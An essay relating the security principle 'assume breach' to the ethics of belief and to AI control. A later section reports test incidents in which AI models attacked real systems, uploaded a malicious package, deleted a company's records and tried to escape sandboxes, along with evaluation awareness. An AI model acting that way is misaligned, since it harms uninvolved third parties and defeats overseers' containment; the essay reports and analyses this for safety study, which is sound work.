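# Assuming a Breach Without Evidence of One: Security Practice, Belief and AI Safety

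## What "assume breach" means and why it seems to conflict with evidence

"Assume breach" is a design rule in computer security under which engineers build and run a system as if an attacker had already got in. They apply it even to networks where nobody has found an intruder. A long tradition in philosophy holds that people should believe only what their evidence supports, and by that standard the engineers seem to be relying on a claim they aren't justified in believing.

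A company's security team might see no alarms, missing files, logins at strange hours or other signs of a breach, and still divide the network into segments so that a laptop in the sales office cannot connect to the payroll server. It might also give each account only the access its owner's job requires, a practice called least privilege. It might log every login, file access and settings change, and pay for software to search the logs. These measures cost money and irritate the sales office, and the team justifies them by saying that it is assuming a breach.

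The measures help only if an attack comes. *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) for people who run sensitive networks, gives some examples. In one, a thief has an employee's real password but is using a strange laptop. On a traditional network the password is often enough. A zero trust system also checks the device, does not recognize it, refuses access and logs the attempt. In a harder case the attacker has taken over the employee's own machine, or is the employee, and so passes both checks. The segments and narrow permissions then limit the attacker to roughly what that employee could reach, which gives the monitoring some time to detect the attack. The NSA concedes that a compromise does happen in this case, but the measures make it smaller.

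### From the castle wall to zero trust

For a generation, most companies took the simpler approach of putting a strong barrier around the network and trusting whatever was inside it. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), an account of Google's internal network, compares this perimeter model to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets over the drawbridge can go anywhere inside.

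The model once made sense. In *Zero Hype*, Weinert (2019), a Microsoft engineer, recalls setting up office networks in 1990, when a company could safely assume that every request came from one of its own employees, using a company machine in a company building. Companies then connected their networks to the internet and bought firewalls to keep strangers out, which Weinert calls "defending our assumptions". Many kept defending those assumptions even after they stopped being true, as staff began to work from home and coffee shops, on their own phones, with software that ran on other companies' servers.

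John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the alternative. The title of Kindervag (2010), *No More Chewy Centers*, refers to an old industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft in the middle. His main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a firm that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus. Cummings sold access to credit reports at $60 apiece. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed kept downloading reports for his partners until 2002. The thieves took about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million. Ford Motor Credit, a customer of the bureaus, noticed the theft. The bureaus themselves saw no sign of an intruder during the two years one was on their networks.

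Kindervag's solution was to stop classifying networks as trusted or untrusted. In his approach, which he called zero trust, engineers secure every connection wherever it comes from, give each user only the access their job requires, and inspect and log all traffic, treating it as hostile until they have verified it. The resulting security architecture checks each request for access, even if it comes from inside the network.

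Google built a working version. An engineer at a desk in a Google building gets a network connection much like a café's. When the engineer opens the code review tool, the laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as a machine Google manages, and the engineer signs in with a password and a second proof of identity. For every request, the software then checks that the person belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. If any check fails, the software refuses the request. The design assumes, in Ward and Beyer's words, that an internal network is "as fraught with danger as the public Internet".

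The standard definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which describes zero trust as a way to make accurate access decisions "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". It compares the old model to an airport where everyone passes one checkpoint and then moves freely around the boarding area as a trusted person. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each door. The idea is older than the name. Rose and colleagues trace it to a US defense project called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, a group that was criticizing reliance on network location in 2004. An executive order has since required US government agencies to adopt the architecture. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) counts 152 activities in the defense department's plan for adopting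 it.

Assume breach developed alongside zero trust. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who headed the NSA's defensive side, told a security forum that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as Fox News reported. Specialists already knew the idea. Rash (2010) observed in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* that good security design had always expected some breaches. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) described an "Assume Breach strategy" in which the company's own specialists act as attackers against its live cloud services, and said the practice was already many years old. Microsoft now teaches assume breach as one of three principles of zero trust, along with verifying explicitly and using least privilege.

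### A report, a forecast or an instruction

Official wordings of the assumption differ, sometimes within one document. In its 2021 guidance, the NSA first wrote that zero trust assumes a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". Its press notice for the guidance (NSA, 2021) left out "likely". Two pages into the guidance, under the heading "Assume breach", the NSA told defenders to proceed as though an adversary "already has presence within the environment", leaving out both "likely" and the alternative that a breach is inevitable. Microsoft, writing in 2021 after intruders had got into many organizations through a supplier's software in the Solorigate attack, advised building systems "assuming that a breach has already happened or soon will". Microsoft (2016) had said only that a breach "may have already taken place without our knowledge". Rose and colleagues write both that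 zero trust models "assume that an attacker is present" and that machines should "act as if" one is.

These sentences mix three meanings of "assume breach". It can be a claim that an intruder is in this network now, a prediction that one will get in sooner or later, or an instruction to build the network so that it would hold up if one were inside.

The forecast can be far more probable than the report, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in any year a company has a one-in-ten chance of a break-in, independent of other years, and that an intruder stays three months on average. Over twenty years the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The chance that somebody is inside on a given day is about 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5%. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a probability between 0 and 1. With these numbers the company should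 have a credence of 0.88 in the forecast that a break-in will happen within twenty years, and 0.025 in the report that someone is inside now. It is roughly fair to call a break-in "inevitable", but "has likely already occurred" would be badly wrong if it meant that someone is inside today.

The two readings also lead to different behavior. A team that read "assume breach" as a report of an actual breach would reset every password tonight, bring in investigators and call the lawyers. The company with the irritated sales office has instead rearranged its network, as a team would if it read the phrase as an instruction.

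The instruction to assume breach is neither true nor false, but the reasons given for it are claims of fact, so evidentialists can still object if those claims lack support. Weinert leans towards the view that the instruction involves no belief. He speaks of operating "as though the enemy is inside your perimeter" and warns that zero trust is not literal, since nobody can run a network while trusting nothing. In the NSA's guidance, however, zero trust assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely occurred, "so" it limits access and looks for malicious activity. The "or" makes this premise easier to support than a flat statement that someone is inside, since the forecast that a breach is inevitable could be enough. But the instruction built on it uses only the stronger claim, that a breach has likely occurred.

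Another Microsoft writer, Shinder, draws a stronger conclusion from a weaker premise. *Lessons Learned* argues that breaches are possible despite every effort at prevention and that the company must "therefore" assume one is "extant or imminent". Taken by itself, that inference would justify far too many assumptions. For example, it is also possible that the chief executive is a foreign agent, but few companies plan around that possibility.

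The official advice sometimes sounds like more than a stipulation. The NSA wants organizations to embrace a "mindset" fully, from the chief executive down, and worries that administrators will grow tired of always assuming that a breach is under way. People do not usually get tired of a stipulation, so the NSA's advice sounds closer to conviction than "build it as if" does.

### Clifford's shipowner

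William Kingdon Clifford, a British mathematician, gave the classic statement of the opposing view in his 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief". Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) retells its central story. A shipowner is about to send passengers across the Atlantic in a ship he suspects is unsound. Repairs would be slow and expensive, so he pushes his doubts aside until he sincerely believes the ship is safe. He sells the tickets, and collects the insurance when the ship sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him", and says he would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

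Clifford's argument seems to support some security practice. A company that trusts its firewall because nothing has gone wrong yet is much like his shipowner. Clifford also thought that people have a duty to keep looking for evidence, and a team that logs everything is doing that. But his rule applies to every belief. An owner who became convinced, without evidence, that a sound ship was rotten would also break it, even though his passengers would be safer for the mistake. A security team that is convinced, without evidence, that there is an intruder breaks the rule in the same way.

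Clifford's successors have softened parts of his view. The general view, called evidentialism, is that what one may believe depends only on one's evidence. It remains the dominant position among philosophers who write on the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many of its defenders add that the strength of a belief should match the strength of the evidence. Strict evidentialists allow no exceptions, but moderate ones let people believe without much evidence when little is at stake, for instance that there is still milk in the fridge. They still hold a military pilot to a high standard about where the target is. This exception is not much use to a company guarding its payroll or a government guarding its secrets, because it applies when the stakes are low.

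A second change concerns whether the rule is a moral one. Clifford thought believing without evidence was morally wrong because of the harm it spreads. Oliveira's *Clifford, William Kingdon* describes how later evidentialists gave up that argument because of simple counterexamples. Richard Feldman pointed to cases where a belief that goes against the evidence saves a life, as it might for a patient whose odds improve if she expects to recover. Susan Haack pointed to trivial beliefs, such as a shopper's unfounded faith that his apples are the best in the store. These evidentialists separate what the evidence supports from what it would be useful or decent to believe, and they defend the rule only for the former. On their view, the usefulness of assuming a breach adds nothing to the case for believing in one, but this leaves open what a defender should do.

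### Four claims that cannot all be true

The conflict between the security rule and the philosophical one comes down to four claims, each of which sounds reasonable alone:

- (a) Responsible defenders rely on the claim that an attacker is inside.
- (b) Nobody should rely on a claim without believing it.
- (c) Nobody should believe a claim without sufficient evidence.
- (d) Defenders often lack sufficient evidence that an attacker is inside.

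Apply these claims to the company with the quiet logs. It lacks sufficient evidence of an intruder, so it should not believe that there is one. If it may rely only on what it believes, it should not rely on there being one either. Yet responsible defenders do rely on this, and "responsible" presumably means that they are doing as they should. So the company both should and should not plan around an attacker inside. The contradiction requires "an attacker is inside" to mean the same thing throughout the list, without switching from the report to the forecast.

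The NSA, Microsoft and the American standards institute all support the claim about responsible defenders. No such institutions back the rule against relying on something you don't believe, but common sense does, since we would fault an engineer who sized a bridge using a load figure she did not believe. The demand for evidence comes from Clifford. Defenders may often be unable to meet it, because Plunkett said in 2010 that "the most sophisticated adversaries are going to go unnoticed on our networks", and if she was right, defenders will often have no evidence of an attacker even when there is one.

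The same puzzle arises with artificial intelligence. Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* (2026) already applies the three principles to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and to the tools developers use to write software. This extends network security to a new kind of user. Some AI safety researchers suspect the model itself may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. If it hides those aims on purpose, researchers call it scheming. AI control broadly means designing on the assumption that a model may be working against its overseers. Developers can make that assumption about a model that has never shown a sign of such aims. They can then use it as a premise in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case is supposed to be supported by evidence, but nobody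 would have evidence for that premise.

Dropping any one of the four claims removes the contradiction. Perhaps defenders are wrong to rely on there being an intruder when they cannot identify one. Perhaps people may rely on things they do not believe, as lawyers and mathematicians seem to do daily. Less evidence might be enough when a mistake would be ruinous, or the burden of proof might fall on whoever claims the network is clean. Each claim has to be tested separately. The one about missing evidence comes first because it is largely a question of fact. Besides its own logs, a company has some evidence from what has happened to other companies whose logs also showed no sign of a breach.

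## The evidence that unseen attacks exist

A defender whose logs show no sign of an attack might still have three worries: the network may contain a flaw that nobody has found, someone may be exploiting a flaw like that somewhere today, or an intruder may be in this particular network now. The evidence for hidden flaws is excellent. The evidence for secret exploitation is weaker, and a company with clean logs has hardly any evidence of an intruder in its own network.

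### Flaws nobody has found

A newly reported software flaw was usually already on people's machines while they thought nothing was wrong, so the number of new reports is also a rough count of flaws that everyone had missed. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries that year in the public register of software flaws, as Cornelißen reported in *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

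VulnCheck attributes most of the rise in reported vulnerabilities to people searching code with AI tools. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at the network company Cisco expect the surge to level off once those tools have worked through old code. If they are right, many of these flaws had been there for years. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks the counts, cautions that part of the growth may come from more organizations filing entries. The recorded flaws are still real even if more organizations are filing them.

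In 2018 Google gave Android users a tool for cropping images. Five years later, researchers found that it left the cropped part in the file and only marked it as cropped, so anyone who had cropped a credit card out of a picture might have shared the card anyway. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, uses this case to argue that engineers must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system, partly because nobody can list in advance every property a secure system needs. The seL4 kernel, the small core of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of code and came with 200,000 lines of mathematical proof that it kept secrets. Four years after the proof of confidentiality, researchers showed that secrets could leak through tiny differences in running time, which the proof had not covered.

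A defender can't identify the flaw in their own network, but has the same kind of reason to believe it exists as people have to believe there will be traffic accidents tomorrow. Clifford would have little reason to object to this belief.

### From a flaw to an attack

As far as anyone can tell, attackers use only a small share of the flaws in the register. The commonly cited figure of about 1.4% is easy to misread because the exploited flaws it counts may date from earlier years. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws it newly listed as exploited during a half-year by the number of flaws published in that half-year (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). It listed 495 in the first half of 2026. By mid-November it had listed 1,363 for the year, and the ratio was still about 1.4%.

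So 1.4% is not the proportion of this year's flaws that attackers have used, because some of the exploited flaws are old and attackers may not use some of the new ones for years. The ratio has also fallen by about half, from 2.7% in late 2023, because the register has grown faster than the list of attacks. Zero Day Clock shows the two counts side by side without calculating a ratio.

A cleaner method is to follow a single year's flaws. VulnCheck (2026) did this for 2025 and found that attackers had exploited 1% of them by the end of the year, or 422 flaws according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. This method misses attacks that happen after the count ends. The result also depends on which list of exploited flaws is used. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted only 324 flaws added to the US government cybersecurity agency's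 list in 2026 by 27 November, which would put the ratio nearer 0.3%. The government list is certainly incomplete. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of the year it saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws on them. Only 12 of those 61 were on the government's list.

Garrity's analysis found evidence that 23.43% of the 495 flaws, or about 116, were exploited on or before the day they were published. At least some of those attackers were using a flaw that defenders could not have looked up. In cases handled by the incident-response firm Mandiant, exploitation similarly came on average seven days before a patch, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026).

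All of these are attacks that somebody eventually noticed. In a column published by USENIX (2019), Dan Geer tried to estimate the total, including exploitation that never comes to public attention. Geer set that hidden share at 50%, "for the sake of argument", to express complete ignorance. The resulting estimate was about 100,000 new untargeted exploits a year, a number that scales directly with that guess. This is an honest way to make the estimate, but it isn't evidence that the hidden half exists.

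Detected intrusions show how long an attacker can go unseen. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, reports a median time before detection of 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. In a companion article, Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stay much longer, often in devices at the edge of the network that keep few logs. Espionage cases can last up to four months. The median has still fallen since 2015, when it was 146 days, according to a news report reposted by Fixed Intel.

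These figures can replace the invented three-month stay in the earlier example, where a company had a one-in-ten chance of a break-in each year. If intruders stayed 14 days on average, the chance that one is inside today would be 0.1 × 14/365, or about 0.4%. If they stayed four months, it would be about 3.3%. The calculation requires the average stay, but Mandiant publishes the median, which a few very long stays would hardly change. The statistics also leave out intruders who are never found.

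In 34% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider, as the American credit bureaus did from Ford. This is good evidence that a company can have an intruder even when its logs show nothing unusual. But the 34% is a share of companies with a known breach. Nobody knows what share of companies with nothing unusual in their logs have an intruder, because nobody has counted the ones that don't.

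The claim that a particular attack is under way is weaker still. Hinton reports that Microsoft's October 2026 security release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers were known to have exploited. A company that picked one of those flaws at random and assumed that intruders were using it would have about a 0.07% chance of picking the one known to have been exploited, and even that flaw might not have been used against the company. Each further detail, such as which intruder or which server, makes the claim less probable. Evidence for it would have to come from the company's own network, such as a strange login or a missing file, and the company has found neither.

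Claim (d), that defenders often lack sufficient evidence of an attacker inside, therefore still holds. They do have strong evidence of flaws, some evidence that attackers secretly exploit such flaws, and a reason to put the chance of an intruder above zero.

### Estimating what the tests have missed

A statistical method gives a better answer than Geer's 50% to at least one question about the unseen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking, and software testers have since adopted it.

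Suppose a tester feeds a program 10,000 random inputs and records the behavior each one produces, such as the path the program takes through its code. Most behaviors appear many times, but 20 appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new behavior is the number of behaviors seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. Here that is 20/10,000, or 1 in 500.

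This works because a test's behavior would be new to someone who had seen the other 9,999 tests only if it appeared in none of them. That is true of 20 of the 10,000 tests, so the next test should have about a 20 in 10,000 chance of showing a new behavior.

The estimate does not show how many behaviors remain unseen. A chance of 1 in 500 could come from one unseen behavior that turns up once in 500 tests, or from 2,000 that each turn up once in a million. A new behavior is also not necessarily a flaw. But a tester who continues until only two behaviors have appeared exactly once in 100,000 tests has learned that inputs of this kind will rarely produce unfamiliar behavior.

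The tester's estimate of 1 in 500 is correct for inputs "of this kind", meaning random inputs from the same source as the tests. It doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses inputs. If a program reads a number between zero and about 4.3 billion and crashes on exactly one value, ten thousand random tests have roughly a 1 in 430,000 chance of hitting that value. The tester will almost certainly never see the crash and will get the same estimate as if it did not exist. An attacker who reads the code and notices the bad value needs only one attempt.

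Suricata, a widely used program for detecting intrusions, had undergone years of automated testing with generated inputs when a person reading the code found a one-line division by zero that could have let an attacker disable it. Böhme draws the general lesson that testing can show that a flaw exists but supports no claim about all of a program's behavior. The security researcher Cormac Herley goes further and argues that nobody can observe security at all.

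### The record for AI models

The nearest thing AI developers have to a register with 100,000 entries is a set of incident reports that they and outside testers published in 2026. In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built all of these tests. Each model's instructions said it had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake it did.

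Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded data about the company's users and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated party's system, then stopped when it recognized that another target was a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort a task that had become impossible, then broke into a third party's machine.

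The models had evidence that these systems were real, but discounted it to differing degrees. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Adding clearer signs of reality to the original record made Mythos 5 more willing to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed, without checking, that it was part of the exercise.

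Mythos 5 looks a little like Clifford's shipowner, but the comparison is limited because Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. In July, the company reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic calls the behavior misaligned, meaning biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task. This definition is broader than a model pursuing its own aims. The behavior was well short of scheming, as Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight.

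The rate of these incidents depends almost entirely on which records are counted. Anthropic reported in July that it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. That search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident, so even a developer with complete logs can overlook an intrusion by its own model. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million records. But most of those records offered no opportunity for such an incident, and only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access to merit a closer look.

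In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic simulated the circumstances behind its own incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

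### Whether test rates carry over to ordinary use

Anthropic also measured how often models try to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program's actions. In September it published results for coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In November the company released Mythos 5.2 and reported a lower tendency to escape (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

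Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in September's coding tasks, yet it did severe harm in 33% of the simulated hacking exercises. Even the ranking of models can change between the two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox in 70% of runs, more often than Mythos 5, but did severe harm in only 27% of the hacking exercises. These percentages describe a model in a particular situation, much as the Good–Turing estimate describes a program under a particular stream of inputs.

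To get a rate for ordinary use, a developer would have to multiply the test rate by how often a similar situation arises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start ten million sessions a day and that one in 100,000 puts the model before an impossible task with a weak boundary, which makes 100 such situations a day. At the rates seen in testing, Mythos 5 would try to cross the boundary 59 times a day (59%) and Opus 5 would try 15 times (15%). If the situation were a thousand times rarer, Mythos 5 would try about once every 17 days. The most important number in this calculation is how often the situation arises, and Anthropic says of its hacking exercise that it does not know how often the conditions behind the harmful actions arise in real use.

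The test rates may be too high for several reasons. In the simulated hacking exercise, an automated auditor tries to draw out bad behavior. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had also correctly written that some part of its surroundings was fake. Anthropic considers the behavior in its incidents unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack, and its released products have safeguards that the tests left out. The sandbox results weaken this reassurance somewhat, because those tasks were ordinary software and data engineering.

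The test rates could also be too low. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and a model could pass by deliberately hiding its aims. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect on the model's behavior. Nobody can correct the test rates for the effect until someone measures it.

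A bad result does carry over in one respect, for the reason Böhme gives about software. A single harmful run proves that a model will act this way in some circumstances. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed that Mythos 5 was capable of misbehavior this severe. By the time of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents.

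A developer therefore has strong evidence that models can have dangerous tendencies that their testers missed, but little idea how often those tendencies matter in ordinary use. The incidents are not evidence that the developer's own model is hiding its aims and working against its overseers. Claim (d) applies to that suspicion as it does to the intruder in the payroll, so a developer who designs for that possibility needs a justification other than having seen it happen.

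## Acting on an assumption without believing it

Claim (b), that nobody should rely on a claim without believing it, fails as a general rule. An engineer who expects twenty-tonne trucks on a bridge but designs it for forty is relying on a load figure she doesn't believe, and people would call her careful. The rule sounded like common sense because we would fault her for relying on a figure she didn't believe if she expected forty-tonne trucks and designed for twenty. We still need to explain what she is doing with the forty-tonne figure if she doesn't believe it, and whether a network team or an AI developer can do the same with the assumption that an attacker is present.

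### Belief, acceptance and supposition

In 1992 the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when the question comes up. To accept it is to have or adopt "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p", as *The premising machine* (Frankish, 2004) quotes him. Someone with this policy uses p as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. To suppose something is to take it as given in order to see what follows. The three attitudes differ in whether people can adopt them at will, whether they vary with context, whether they come in degrees and whether they depend on evidence.

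People cannot believe things on request. The American philosopher William Alston illustrated this by imagining an offer of $500 million to start believing, right now, that the United States is still a British colony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* also describes philosophers who think that people can choose what to believe when their evidence is evenly balanced. Even if they are right, that doesn't much help the company with quiet logs, because a chance of a few percent that an intruder is inside today is far from even. But the company can decide in a meeting to accept that there is an intruder without believing it.

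Belief also stays the same from one setting to the next. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, points out that it would be odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. A lawyer, however, can accept a client's innocence in the courtroom but not at brunch with friends.

Beliefs come in degrees, but Cohen treats acceptance as all or nothing, since an argument either uses a premise or doesn't. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, shows that the accepted premise can itself state a probability. For example, a hiker can accept that the chance of rain is 50% and plan on that basis.

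| | Belief | Acceptance | Supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary? | Not directly | Yes, within limits | Yes, almost without limit |
| Varies with context? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comes in degrees? | Yes | No, according to Cohen | No |
| Answers to evidence? | Yes | Partly; practical reasons count too | No |

Acceptance and supposition look similar in this table. The main difference is that people act on what they accept. Soter can suppose that there are angry elephants outside her apartment and work out what would follow, but to accept it she would have to act as if they were there, and she doubts that she could. A security team that spends an afternoon working out what a thief could do with a stolen password is supposing that a thief has one. If the team then moves the payroll server in response, it has accepted that assumption.

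Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, uses "acceptance" more strictly than Cohen. His example is a football captain who must line up the defense before he knows the other team's next play. The captain might accept that the quarterback will call a run up the middle, which for Alston means regarding it as true. Or he might adopt it as a working assumption because he has to act on something, without taking a stand on whether it is true. By Alston's standard, the company whose logs show no sign of a breach has only a working assumption. Cohen's definition, which includes "positing" and "postulating", is broad enough to cover both.

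### The builder and the bet

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that people often have good practical reasons to accept something in one setting that they would not accept in another. In his best-known example, quoted at length in Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, a man has to decide now whether to do a construction project all at once or in two parts, and he isn't sure he can afford to do it all at once. The subcontractors can each give him only a range of costs. He takes it for granted that each will come in at the top of the range, and then checks whether he has enough money. He would not take this for granted if somebody offered him a bet on the actual total, with the prize going to the closest guess.

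Suppose a builder has $140,000 and five subcontractors, each of whom will charge between $20,000 and $30,000. If they all charge the maximum, the bill will be $150,000, so he splits the project. If he had to bet on the actual bill, he would guess about $125,000. This is consistent, because he is budgeting for the highest bill and betting on a likely one.

A security team that assumes a breach reasons much like the builder, who doesn't know the final bill but decides how to stage the work as if every cost will be at the top of its range. The team doesn't know whether anyone has got in, but it decides how to divide the network by imagining an attacker in control of an employee's account. If someone offered its members even odds on whether investigators would find an intruder this week, they would bet against it. A team that would bet on finding one believes that it has been breached, and should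 contact its lawyers.

The comparison is weaker for the top of the range, because the carpenter gave the builder a highest figure and nobody gives a security team one. The attacker might have one stolen password or every administrator's account, so the team has to decide in its threat model how much access to assume. The builder will also see the final bill, whereas the team may never learn whether anyone was there.

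### Five reasons to accept what one does not believe

Bratman lists five grounds for acceptance of this kind. The builder's is that one error would do more harm than the other, since running out of money halfway is much worse than taking longer to finish. This is also the main reason to assume a breach, although it doesn't settle how much money or effort a precaution is worth.

Accepting an assumption without believing it can also simplify a problem. People use Newton's laws to work out where a ball will land, although they know that the laws are not exactly true. Similarly, a team that checks every request for access doesn't have to estimate how trustworthy each part of the building is. Acceptance can help people cooperate, too. A network engineer might put the chance of an intruder at one in thirty and the payroll manager at one in a thousand, but they can agree to design the network as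 if there were an intruder without settling who is right.

Bratman's fourth ground is a special relationship, and in security it mostly counts against assuming a breach. He imagines a man whose close friend is accused of a terrible crime on strong evidence. Out of loyalty, the man may take his friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, though not when sitting on a jury. In an office, the same loyalty would be a reason to trust colleagues. That is reasonable in social life, but it is a bad way to decide who can download credit reports, as the American credit bureaus learned when a help-desk worker sold them.

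The last reason to act on an assumption without believing it is that nobody can plan without taking some things for granted. Bratman's soldier doubts that he will survive the day, but plans his tour of the battlefield as though he will. A network designer likewise has to assume that something works, perhaps the software that checks passwords. So this reason supports assuming that part of the system has *not* been breached.

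### Paglieri's simpler explanation

Paglieri thinks that beliefs and wishes can explain these cases without a separate attitude of acceptance. The builder believes that costs at the top of the range are unlikely but possible, and that they would put him in serious financial trouble, which he wants to avoid. Paglieri finds it clearer to say that the builder does not want to risk high costs than to say that he accepts that they will happen.

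The invented figures provide a test of this. If each cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and the costs are independent, the chance that the total will exceed the builder's $140,000 is 1 in 120. If all five costs rise and fall together, perhaps because they depend on the price of materials, the chance is 1 in 5. A builder guided by the probabilities and his wish to stay solvent would weigh the chance of a shortfall against the cost of splitting the project. At 1 in 120 he might well do it all at once, and at 1 in 5 he probably wouldn't. Bratman's builder splits the project either way, because he budgets for $150,000 without considering how likely that total is. Cohen's word "policy" describes his budgeting better than a list of his beliefs and wishes does.

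Paglieri replies in a footnote that the builder might hold a general belief that it is rational to be prudent whenever something very important is at stake. That belief would explain why he ignores the odds in this case, but it would do so by giving him a reason to adopt a policy, and he still has the policy. Paglieri ends up keeping the word "acceptance" for a readiness to act on a proposition only when certain conditions hold, which is fairly close to what Bratman wanted. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether this readiness is a basic attitude or a by-product of other attitudes.

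Either answer resolves the puzzle about security. If Bratman is right, the builder properly relies on a claim he does not believe, so claim (b) is false. If Paglieri is right, the builder relies only on things he believes, including that high costs are possible. A security team would likewise rely on its belief that an attacker *may* be inside, for which it has some evidence. Claim (b) could then be true, and claim (a), that responsible defenders rely on the claim that an attacker *is* inside, would be false.

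Paglieri's explanation requires a stronger belief than the one he attributes to the builder, though. The plumber could also charge twice the top of the range, but the builder does not budget for that. The builder must believe something more definite, for instance that the estimates are honest and that costs near the top are a realistic prospect.

### "If this account is compromised"

Much of the reasoning behind assume breach does not need the premise that someone is inside. A team that separates the sales office from payroll can defend its design by saying that if a given account is compromised, the loss is at most L. The team can say this while being almost certain that the account is safe, just as a landlord can say that if the kitchen catches fire, the door will hold the fire back for half an hour.

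In a 1929 passage that Paglieri quotes, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described how people assess conditional statements. When two people argue over "If p will q?" and both are unsure whether p is true, they add p hypothetically to what they know and then argue about q. In terms of probability, the support for "if A then B" is P(B|A), the probability of B given A. This support does not depend on how likely A is, as long as A has some chance of being true.

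Suppose an intruder could do $5 million of damage with access to a company's whole network, but only $200,000 with access to just the systems the sales office needs. On an undivided network, a thief with a salesperson's password could do the full $5 million of damage. The company divides the network and claims that the loss from a compromised sales account is now at most $200,000.

The company can test that claim today, without any sign of an intruder. One engineer tries to open the payroll server from a sales laptop. Another checks the firewall rules and finds an old backup server connected to both the sales and payroll networks. Until they disconnect it, the company can't justify its claim, even if the logs show nothing unusual. Suppose that after the repair, the engineers are 95% confident that if someone took over a sales account, they couldn't reach the payroll server. That confidence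 can stay at 95% whether the chance that someone has taken over an account is 0.4% or 3.3%.

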